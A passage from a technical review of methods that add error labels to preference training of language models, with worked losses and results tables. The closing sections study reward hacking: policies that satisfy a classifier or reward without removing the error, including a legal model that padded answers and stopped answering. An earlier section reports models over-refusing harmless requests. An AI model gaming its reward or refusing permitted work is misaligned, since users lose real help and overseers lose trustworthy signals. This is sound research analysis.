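where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is an ordinary reward for helpfulness and the main features $\phi_i$ are the probabilities of "yes". Each weight $w_i$ acts as its own lambda, negative for faults. The team doesn't set the weights by hand. A short optimisation chooses them so that, as far as possible, a better response outscores a worse one by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness reward gives a polite refusal 0.2 and an otherwise identical but judgmental refusal 0.6. The weight on "judgmental" then has to be −1.4 or lower.

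In blind ratings by the researchers, the model trained with rules refused far fewer harmless requests than a model trained on human safety ratings, answering 97.0% of them compared with 84.7%. It was slightly less safe, with 97.3% of its responses free of disallowed content, compared with 100% for the other model. A model trained only for helpfulness answered 98.1% of harmless requests, and 93.6% of its responses were free of disallowed content.

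This worked because refusing can be a named error. The rules rank refusing a harmless request below answering it helpfully. A model can learn this from human comparisons only if the annotators include enough bad refusals. The annotators had not included enough in the team's first run with human ratings, and the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The grader also has to be capable. The largest grading model was right on 93.6% of questions and the smallest on 43.8%, and policies trained with weaker graders refused more often.

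### Why a reward model needs a zero point

Classification can also be used one step earlier, in the loss that trains the reward model. A reward model trained only on comparisons can rank answers, but its scores have no fixed zero because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if that number varies from prompt to prompt. The model therefore can't distinguish two safe answers, one slightly better than the other, from two dangerous answers with the same gap.

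In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues fix this with a second term. They train a *cost model*, whose score $c$ (now any real number rather than a probability) is higher for more harmful answers. Annotators compare two answers and also mark each as safe or unsafe. In the version of the loss given in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), with the letters changed so that $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one,

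$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_s\,c(x,y_s)\big)\big].$$

The sign $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first average is the usual ranking loss. The second is a binary classification loss with the boundary at zero, so it is low when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

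Suppose both answers are safe, and compare two cost models that give them the same ranking and the same gap.

| Costs of two safe answers | Ranking loss | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 4.36 |

The ranking loss is the same for both models, but the classification loss is higher for the second, which would treat both safe answers as dangerous. The appendix of Meta's Llama 2 report (2023) describes a similar addition, an auxiliary safety loss for the reward model.

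Sparrow's preference model sets its zero point differently. When raters mark every candidate reply as bad, Glaese and colleagues calculate the loss as if the raters had chosen an extra reply with a score of 0. If three bad replies score 1 each, the loss is 2.21, and if they score −2 each, it is 0.34. Training therefore pushes the scores of such replies below zero. The model also has an auxiliary classification loss in the strict sense, which trains it to predict whether a reply is plausible and supported by its cited evidence. Glaese and colleagues report that both additions made the model better at predicting preferences.

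The zero point matters only for some uses of the cost. If the policy maximises $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed $\lambda$, adding a constant to all costs changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the expected gradient stays the same. The zero point matters when a developer compares the cost with a threshold, such as to filter data or block an answer. It also matters if the penalty is the error probability $\sigma(c)$ instead of the raw cost. Lowering the cost from 1 to −1 reduces that probability from 0.73 to 0.27, but lowering it from −3 to −5 only reduces it from 0.05 to 0.01. A probability penalty therefore mostly affects answers near the boundary, while a raw cost penalty keeps rewarding the policy for making safe answers safer.

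Dai and colleagues needed a threshold because they train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the policy's objective as maximising $r - \lambda(c - d)$, with $\lambda$ adjusted during training.

Later methods keep the separate cost but change the limit or the training. *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a constraint that must hold with high probability. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward and cost while the model generates text.

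### Rubrics and current practice

The methods above use a list of errors fixed in advance. In late 2024 and 2025, developers began writing a new list for each prompt. A *rubric* is a set of weighted criteria for judging answers to one question. A language model usually writes it, sometimes from a reference answer. The same model or a second one grades the policy's answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses the weighted score as the reward.

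Some rubrics include named errors with negative weights. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that asks for 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional points get weights from 1 to 5, while "pitfalls", meaning common mistakes or omissions, get −1 or −2. For a question about conservation of energy, one pitfall is failing to mention that the calculation neglects friction. An answer that gains 5 for an essential point and 3 for an important one, but loses 2 for a pitfall, would score 6.

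A pitfall is an error label that applies to a single question. It can be much more specific than "false causality", and it needs no taxonomy that covers every subject. However, the rubric's writer has to anticipate the mistake, so an unexpected one may go unpenalised. Writing a rubric for every training prompt is also expensive, and some developers start from a general rubric for each subject and adapt it.

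Lambert describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. It takes methods that worked for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and extends them to questions without a checkable answer. Lambert thinks developers generally don't need to train a special judge, because leading models already judge well unless the task depends on private information. In 2026, an AI judgment cost less than a cent, while a human preference label cost a dollar or more.

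A developer who wanted fewer false-cause errors in a model's arguments today would probably write that fault into a rubric and have a strong model grade outputs against it, rather than attach a classification head to the policy. Large laboratories keep many training details private, so it is hard to know how often they give named errors negative weights.

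## Putting error labels into the preference loss itself

Grading fresh answers throughout training takes much more work than DPO, which needs only a fixed set of pairs. Several methods avoid this extra work by using error labels to change DPO's pairs or loss, with no separate classification term. A label can determine which answer is preferred, how far it must score above the other, how much each word counts, or which bad answers the model trains on.

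### F-DPO

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that annotators often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, they may prefer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to a bare "Canberra", and DPO then trains the model to repeat the mistake.

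Their method, F-DPO, gives every answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. When the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the program swaps them. It then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w))\big)\Big].$$

As in DPO, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began. If both answers have the same label, $h_l - h_w$ is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If only the dispreferred answer is hallucinated, the factual answer needs an extra margin of $\lambda$, which is 100 in the main experiments.

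In the Australia example, the program first swaps the answers so that "Canberra" wins. The table shows that pair through training, assuming $\beta = 0.1$. The lead is $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, and the gradient weight measures how strongly training on the pair pushes the two answers apart.

| Lead of "Canberra" | DPO loss | DPO gradient weight | F-DPO loss | F-DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
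| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 10.0 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 | 9.0 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 5.0 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0.693 | 0.050 |

At the start, F-DPO's push is only twice as strong as DPO's. The difference is larger at a lead of 50, where DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair and F-DPO's push is still at nearly full strength. A lead of 100 is less extreme than it sounds, because in a 200-token hallucinated answer it amounts to cutting each token's probability by about 40%.

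The table may also explain why the exact value of $\lambda$ matters little. The initial gradient weight is 0.088 with $\lambda = 20$, 0.099 with 50 and 0.100 with 100. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise found strong gains at 20 and consistent results from 50 to 100.

The label changes how hard and how long the loss pushes the model towards the words of one answer and away from the words of the other, but it doesn't change the direction of the push. F-DPO therefore prioritises factual errors without giving the model any information about what the errors were.

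Neither part of the method is entirely new. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general loss with a target margin, and F-DPO is the special case in which the target depends on the labels. The safety method SafeDPO also combines flipping with a margin of the same form as F-DPO's. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic addition that does not follow from the method's objective.

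### F-DPO's results

Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. Under the labelling prompt, even a vague or incomplete answer counts as hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The final 45,000 pairs consist of 20,000 in which only the dispreferred answer is hallucinated, 15,000 with two factual answers and 10,000 with two hallucinated ones.

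The table gives hallucination rates on held-out prompts for the five models on which the team tested flipping and the margin separately.

| Model | Untrained | Plain DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
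| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

The headline result is Qwen3-8B's fall from 42.4% to 8.4%, of which plain DPO accounts for 12 points and the labels for the other 22. Plain DPO made four of these five models worse, so on those, part of the labels' effect was to reverse that harm. On Gemma-2-2B, which is not in the table, F-DPO's rate of 11.6% was still above the untrained model's 9.8%, but the difference was well within chance. Across three random seeds on Llama-3.2-1B, DPO averaged 41.3% and F-DPO 29.2%, with little variation between seeds.

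The "margin only" column probably reflects more than the margin's effect. Without flipping, a pair whose preferred answer is the hallucinated one has $h_l - h_w = -1$. The formula then adds 100 in that answer's favour, which reduces the pair's gradient weight to almost zero. If the program follows the published formula, this run also effectively discards the mislabelled pairs. Isolating the margin's effect would require a control that only deletes those pairs.

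The hallucination rate also measures more than false statements. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data, also scored each answer from 0 to 10, and anything below 5 counted as a hallucination. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request for a guide to cracking an agency's encryption, and a 9 to a refusal. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini's scores did correlate well with human ratings on a sample ($r = 0.8$).

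The improvement mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 1.7% of its answers before F-DPO and 3.0% after, a difference of about ten answers, which could be chance. On the other six models, F-DPO changed the rate by at most two percentage points. The gap between Qwen3-8B's original 1.7% here and its 42.4% on the first set of prompts suggests that something about the first set was unusually hard for it.

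TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gives better evidence that the effect can carry over. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### Weighting answers by severity

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a severity score instead of a binary label, which would treat a wrong date and an invented person as equally bad. Its method, HD-DPO, is for models that describe images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, checks each sentence for six kinds of hallucination (object, attribute, position, action, number and miscellaneous), explains each error and writes a minimally corrected version.

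The severity score multiplies two numbers. The first is 0.5 if the model identifies its own error when asked, 1 if it does so only after being given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still fails to. The second is 1 for one kind of error, plus 0.5 for each further kind, with a 20% increase if an object is wrong. A sentence that gets both the number and the position of some children wrong scores $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ if the model never identifies the error. A sentence that gets a car's colour wrong scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ if the model identifies the error when asked.

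The average over an answer's faulty sentences, weighted by length, is $s$, which enters the loss as a multiplier on the dispreferred answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w - s\,\beta\,\Delta_l\big).$$

With $s = 2.25$, gradient descent pushes the bad answer down 2.25 times as hard as it pushes the good one up. Unlike F-DPO's margin, this weight makes the loss on a severe pair fall sooner, because each drop in the bad answer's probability counts 2.25 times. DPO's derivation also no longer holds, because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels only if both answers have the same weight.

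HD-DPO also multiplies the model's representation of the relevant image regions by $s$, to draw attention to them. For mild errors $s$ is below 1, so the same step makes those regions less prominent.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with an invented object | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 58% |
| Plain DPO, random images | 6.1% | 51% |
| Plain DPO, images chosen as error-prone | 5.6% | 49% |
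| Severity weight in the loss | 4.5% | 44% |
| Severity weight in the loss and on image regions | 4.1% | 41% |

On captions, plain DPO achieved about 97% of the full method's improvement. The severity weights seem to have helped more on MMHal-Bench, but that benchmark has only 96 questions, so the drop from 49% to 44% is a difference of about five answers.

Xu and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000 examples of each kind of error. Training on object errors reduced the rate of invented objects the most, from 47.3% to 36.7%, but training on attribute errors reduced it almost as much, to 37.7%. Learning to avoid one kind of error apparently helps a model avoid others, at least in image descriptions.

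### Weighting lines and words

Labels can also mark where the error is. An early example is *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Its model wrote reports on chest X-rays and had learned from real reports to compare each image with an earlier one. It did so even when it had no earlier image, writing lines such as "There has been interval increase in right-sided opacity".

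GPT-4 went through 19,806 real reports line by line, removing or rewriting references to earlier exams. The original became the dispreferred answer and the edited version the preferred one. In the loss, the team replaced each answer's log-probability with a weighted sum over its lines:

$$f(\pi,y,x) = \sum_i a_i \log\pi(y_i\,|\,x,y_{<i}), \qquad a_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if line } i \text{ refers to an earlier exam or is a rewrite}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

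Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ ignores every line that GPT-4 left alone.

| Training | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports with a major error (33 cases read by experts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 70% |

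Again, most of the improvement came from the preference pairs. Imitating the edited reports barely helped, while plain DPO on the same reports removed over two-thirds of the invented references. Halving the weight of the other lines removed more, but apparently made the reports less accurate. Only seven more reports had major errors, but an automatic measure of clinical accuracy also fell clearly.

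Banerjee and colleagues introduced the weights because they worried that DPO would penalise the correct lines in a dispreferred report. But the preferred report contains the same lines, and the gradients from shared text tend to cancel. This may be why ignoring those lines completely made so little difference.

GPT-4's labels were also unreliable. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams, often marking lines that contained them as clean.

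*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) introduces TL-DPO, which applies the preference loss to individual words. If a model reads a clock as 11:20 and the right time is 15:26, TL-DPO compares only "11:20" with "15:26" and leaves the rest of the sentence out of the loss. A second term raises the correct answer's probability given the full image relative to its probability when a mask covers the clock face, so the model has to use that part of the image.

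Yoon and colleagues offer a proof that ignoring the other words loses nothing. But it assumes that the targeted words account for the whole difference in quality between the two answers, which is nearly the conclusion. The assumption is reasonable for a misread clock but less so for a fallacy, where each sentence may be fine on its own and the error is in how one follows from another.

On LLaVA-1.5, a measure of invented objects fell from 66.8 to 14.6 with the word-level term alone and to 20.1 with both terms, though the combination did better on most general tests. The main comparisons don't include plain DPO trained on the same pairs, so we can't tell how much the targeting contributes. Side effects also varied by model, with InternVL-2.5 improving on all four general tests and Qwen-VL-Chat getting worse on all of them.

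### Choosing which bad answers to show

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses error types to create the training data and does not change the loss. The model receives a good answer and an instruction to add a particular kind of error, which can be a factual or calculation mistake ("correctness"), a flaw in logic, or a hallucination. The altered version becomes the bad answer. Training then uses KTO, which learns from individually marked answers, and does not use the type label.

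This solves a problem with preference data, where the "bad" answer is often fine. Qwen2.5-72B found 6,515 hallucinations in the original answers and 47,069 in the rewritten ones.

Rao and colleagues also ran a control in which the model adds errors of no particular type. Most studies of error labels lack this control. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, and the average is over seven measures.

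| Bad answers used in training | Average | TruthfulQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 64.3 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| The dataset's own | 65.7 | 51.0 | 46.8 |
| Rewritten, no particular error type | 68.5 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| Rewritten with logic errors | 69.1 | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| Rewritten with correctness errors | 68.3 | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| Rewritten with hallucinations | 69.9 | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Equal mix of the three types | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.5 |

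Unspecified errors produced 4.2 points of the 5.9-point gain, and specifying the error types added the other 1.7. Specifying types helped most clearly with hallucinations and on TruthfulQA. In mathematics, answers with logic or correctness errors were less useful than answers with unspecified errors. The paper reports one run per condition, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

The size of the errors mattered as much as their type. With no type specified, the average score rose from 66.4 for minor errors to 68.5 for major ones, then fell to 64.4 when the answers were almost entirely wrong, probably because the model learns little from a bad answer it would never have written. The average also rose with the quality of the rewriting, from 66.4 when a 1.5B model wrote the errors to 70.2 when the 7B model wrote its own and 71.0 when a 72B model wrote them.

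### Penalising the reference model's own answer

All these pairs are fixed before training, so they may not include the answers the model is most inclined to give. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds one such answer to each pair. It is the reference model's greedy answer $y_g$, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. The loss becomes

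$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, w\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g), \qquad w = \max\big(0,\; \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\big).$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ falls as $y_g$ becomes less likely. The weight $w$ gates the penalty, and no gradient flows through it. If the policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −30 and the dispreferred one −34, $w$ is zero and there is no penalty. If the two values are swapped, $w$ is 4.

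Because $w$ uses total log-probabilities, it also depends on length. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 300-token preferred answer and a 200-token dispreferred one give $w = 50$, although the two are equally likely per token under the policy.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's and corrects for length, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 66.9% to 78.2%. Sun did not test factuality or any other specific error.

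The method uses no error labels, so it penalises good greedy answers along with bad ones. Sun lists separating the two as future work. Error labels could separate them, so that the penalty applies only when $y_g$ contains the fault in question. The method would then be close to the classifier penalties used in reinforcement learning, but would need only one extra answer per prompt, generated in advance.

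### Labels in the loss and labels in a head

| Method | Labels required | Source of the labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPO | Error type of each bad answer | The instruction given to ChatGPT | A head with about 57,000 parameters |
| F-DPO | Factual or not, for each answer | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| HD-DPO | Error types in each sentence, with explanations | GPT-4V and the model itself | Corrected answers and an object detector |
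| Weighted DPO for radiology | Relevant or not, for each line | GPT-4 | Edited reports |
| TL-DPO | Position of the wrong words | ChatGPT, by comparing answers | Corrected answers and object locations in the image |
| SeaPO | Error type, only when creating the data | The instruction given to the model | None |
| Sun's penalty | None | – | One extra answer per prompt |

The methods that change the loss or the data add no parameters to the model, but this saves little because a classification head is tiny. Annotation takes more work, and the amount depends more on how detailed the labels are than on where they enter training. FIPO and SeaPO get their labels with almost no extra work, because the instruction that produces each bad answer already includes the error type. HD-DPO and TL-DPO need a strong model to find and correct each error.

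A classification head can use the names of errors directly, but a margin or weight needs a number, so someone has to decide how much worse a false cause is than an equivocation. The loss then treats any two types with the same number identically. HD-DPO starts with six categories but reduces them to one score before training.

The best argument for a classification term is that it treats all false-cause arguments alike, whatever their wording, so it could in principle help the model generalise from one example to another. A margin can't do this, although it acts more directly on what the model writes.

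Better pairs may make the head unnecessary, because many pairs that differ only in the faulty step could teach the model what false causes have in common. The results from HD-DPO, radiology and SeaPO suggest that good pairs provide most of the benefit and that the extra use of labels adds less. F-DPO is the exception on most of the models tested, although its labels also repaired pairs that were the wrong way round.

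FIPO's 11-point gain over CPO on identical pairs is the main evidence on the other side. But the pairs Mouchel and colleagues used were obviously weak, because ChatGPT's fallacies looked little like the policy's own. The classification head may have compensated for this weakness, in which case it would add little to good pairs.

No published study appears to compare a classification head with a label-dependent margin, or with better-chosen pairs, on the same data. A fairly small experiment could do so. It would use two sets of pairs on the same debate topics: FIPO's original pairs, and an equal number in which the bad argument is the policy's own and the good one corrects only the faulty step. On each set, researchers would train with four objectives:

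- CPO alone;
- CPO with a head trained on the true error types;
- CPO with the same head trained on shuffled types;
- CPO with a margin that depends on the error type.

Each objective would need the same amount of tuning on separate topics, several random seeds, and a judge other than the model that labelled the data. About 1,000 test topics would be enough to detect a difference between fallacy rates of 17% and 22% 80% of the time. FIPO's 400 topics would be enough only for a gap of about 8 percentage points.

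The most informative comparison would be CPO trained on the better pairs, with and without the true-label head. If the true-label head still reduced fallacies and the shuffled head didn't, the error types would be adding something that the pairs alone do not. If the true-label head helped only on FIPO's original pairs, developers would do better to spend their annotation budget on improving the pairs.

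## How the penalty can be satisfied without removing the error

A model can reduce the added loss and still make the error. How this happens depends on where the scored texts come from. FIPO's texts are fixed, so the policy can't write new text that exploits the classification head's mistakes, but the head can learn to predict the labels from a cue unrelated to logic. When a classifier scores text that the policy has just written, training can push the policy towards answers whose errors the classifier misses.

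### Detecting the author instead of the fallacy

FIPO's sound arguments come from an existing dataset and its fallacious ones from ChatGPT, so a classifier could separate them by learning ChatGPT's writing style. It might also identify some of the fallacious arguments by length alone. The fallacious argument is longer in all three example pairs that Mouchel and colleagues print (18 words against 10, 16 against 3, and 14 against 12).

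The classifier that supplied PPO's reward was Electra, a small language model from 2020, and it told the two kinds of argument apart with over 95% accuracy. People found a similar task much harder. When three paid annotators each sorted the same 200 arguments into FIPO's 14 classes, at least two of them agreed on only 47% of the arguments, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the annotators had 14 options where Electra had two, and they read different arguments. Still, it would be surprising if a small classifier had almost solved a problem on which people agree so rarely.

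Electra may therefore have learned to detect authorship. This is an inference, but it would help explain why 26% of Llama-2's arguments were still fallacious after PPO. Supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy to write like the existing dataset. A classifier that responds to ChatGPT's style would give nearly all of the policy's arguments a good score, whether or not they were fallacious, so PPO would have little to learn from.

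A fairly easy test would settle whether Electra detects fallacies or authorship. Researchers would need the two combinations missing from the data: sound arguments written by ChatGPT under the same word limit, and fallacious arguments written by the kind of people who wrote the sound ones. Electra should pass ChatGPT's sound arguments and flag the human fallacies if it detects fallacies, and do the opposite if it detects authorship.

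FIPO's head can't rely on authorship alone, because it also has to distinguish ChatGPT's fallacies from one another. Under the published weights, a head that uses only the frequency of each label can reach a classification loss of about 0.26. Using authorship too would lower the loss to about 0.20, and reducing it further requires distinguishing the types of fallacy. But each type may also have cues unrelated to the error itself, since ChatGPT was given a definition and a few examples of a fallacy before writing one. Shuffling the fallacy types, as in the control proposed earlier, would not remove the authorship cue, because every sound argument would keep its correct label.

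### Why more data from the same two sources doesn't help

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a fixed pair of sources gives away. Let $p_w$ be the share of preferred answers with some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and $p_l$ the share of dispreferred answers with it. A classifier that sees only this feature, and flips a coin when both answers have it or both lack it, picks the preferred answer with accuracy

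$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

Suppose "therefore" appears in 60% of the fallacious arguments and 4% of the sound ones. The word alone then identifies the fallacious argument in 78% of pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the gap comes from how the two authors write. A feature can also be informative within one subject but not overall. If one source uses more headings than the other in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, the average gap may be zero, but a model that recognises the subject can still use headings to tell the sources apart.

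Curci and colleagues tested this on preference data in which a larger model wrote every preferred answer and a smaller model wrote every dispreferred one. A simple classifier using 11 formatting features, none of them length, separated the two models' answers to maths problems with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

When the team trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on the original dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the answers came from fixed pairs of models instead, the average fell by 0.1 points. Across the team's runs, policies learned to rank the fixed pairs' answers much more accurately than the original ones, but didn't improve as much on the benchmarks.

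The original data also had a judge, so the team then drew answers from nine models without a judge and used the models' benchmark results to decide which answer to prefer. Compared with fixed pairs, this raised the average gain for three of the four models tested, including from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B. The results remained well below those with judged data, so mixing the sources removes only part of the problem.

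*More is Less* (2025) reports a similar failure in safety training with DPO. Its data was built much like FIPO's, with preferred responses from an existing dataset and dispreferred ones generated by models. Neither matching the average length of the two sets nor filtering out pairs that differed in relevance solved the problem. The cue a model is using can evidently be hard to find, which is a reason to have the same author write both sides of every pair.

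### Pairs that differ only in their logic

Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to debias a fallacy detector with matched pairs of arguments. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, each with a sound and a fallacious version that were as similar as possible. In one pair, the sound version is that a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours, so he is probably hungry. The fallacious version is that he hasn't eaten for 12 hours, so he must be a terrible guitar player. Because both contain "so", have the same structure and come from the same author, none of these features can predict the label.

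The detector was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model often used for classification. Singh trained it on news comments with and without the new pairs, then tested it on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit.

| Training data | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught | F1 on held-out news comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments only | 64.0% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| News comments and pairs | 26.7% | 95.3% | 86.6% |

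The detector's false positives fell from 96 to 40 out of 150 sound arguments, and it also caught more of the real fallacies. The improvement on news comments was tiny. Testing on data from the same source as the training data can therefore hide a serious shortcut, and Electra's 95% probably comes from such a test.

The reduction is far too large to be chance variation in the test items, although Singh ran each version with only one random seed. About 60% of the sound test arguments deliberately contained triggers such as "experts say" or "therefore", so 64% overstates how often the original detector would raise false alarms on ordinary text. Singh also did not test the same number of new arguments in unmatched form, so some of the benefit may have come from training on more sound arguments that contain "because" and "so". Some of the pairs are not close matches. In another example, one plant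 dies from lack of sunlight and the other dies after someone plays rock music.

Nobody seems to have used pairs like these in an auxiliary loss. They would probably suit a classification head better than DPO, because training with DPO on near-identical answers risks making the good one less likely too. A classification head classifies each argument separately, so its loss doesn't have to push the probabilities of two almost identical texts apart.

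### What 95.5% agreement with GPT-4 shows

A judge that relies on shortcuts could make a method look better than it is, so the case for FIPO also depends on whether GPT-4's verdicts are reliable. The main check on them is that paid annotators agreed with the verdicts 95.5% of the time, but the annotators saw each verdict and only had to click "agree" or "disagree".

The annotators' agreement with one another suggests that this may show little. The team reports a Randolph's kappa of 0.64, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. That means two annotators gave the same response 82% of the time. Three people who each clicked "agree" nine times in ten, without reading anything, would also match each other 82% of the time, and their majority would side with GPT-4 in 97% of cases. The annotators may well have read carefully, but the published numbers are close to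 what inattentive annotators would produce.

People tend to adopt suggested labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes of quotes from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often took them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. Language models graded against the resulting labels appeared significantly more accurate. Finding fallacies is probably less subjective than choosing themes, but the 47% majority rate suggests that it is still quite subjective, so the same effect could occur.

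The FIPO team also classified 200 generated arguments by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 often labelled as faulty generalisation what the team labelled as false causality. This doesn't affect the total fallacy rate, but it makes it less certain that almost all of FIPO's improvement was in faulty generalisation. The team also found more fallacies of relevance than GPT-4 did, so a policy that replaced sweeping claims with irrelevant ones would score better on GPT-4's labels than on the team's.

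Random mistakes by the judge are less of a concern. An earlier study that Mouchel and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 detected fallacies with 86% accuracy. If it misjudges 14% of sound arguments and 14% of fallacious ones, a policy that never committed a fallacy would have a measured fallacy rate of 14%, and the measured rates for Llama-2 would correspond to the true rates below.

| Method | Measured fallacy rate | True rate, if GPT-4 errs equally on all arguments |
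|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.5% | 28% |
| CPO | 28% | 19% |
| FIPO | 17% | 4% |

Errors of this kind make the difference between methods look smaller. GPT-4's errors could create a false improvement only if they depended on something that FIPO changed, such as the arguments' style. People could test for this by classifying arguments from FIPO and CPO without seeing GPT-4's answers or the name of the method.

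Even careful experts may not agree on a single correct label. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition on detecting 20 fallacies in Italian social media posts. Two experts annotated the posts over five rounds, discussing their differences each time. They corrected mistakes but kept genuine disagreements, and the organisers scored every system against both sets of labels. For example, one expert marked a hasty generalisation in a cut-off post about a virus mutation, while the other saw only an attempt to sow doubt. The best system had a micro F1 (over all types together) of 56.4%.

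FIPO gives each argument exactly one label, so its loss penalises a head for predicting a second label that an expert would also accept. Cross-entropy can handle such cases if the target splits the probability, for example 0.5 for each of two plausible fallacies. Labelling would then cost more, because several people would have to annotate every argument.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

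A policy trained on freshly sampled text can discover classifier weaknesses that no fixed dataset contains. In an extreme example, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked both a reward and the true results. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward counted case citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right.

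| 320 legal questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

During training, the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The model wrote until it reached the limit of 256 tokens, which often left no room for the final line with its answer. It may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk say their experiment can't separate these explanations for the missing answers. The model gave only about 35 answers after training, so the apparent rise in accuracy on answered questions could be due to chance.

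The collapse barely showed in their measure of truth, even though accuracy fell by 43 points. The measure gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Going by the table, the average score would have been about 0.10 before training, because right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and about 0.03 afterwards, because there were hardly any answers.

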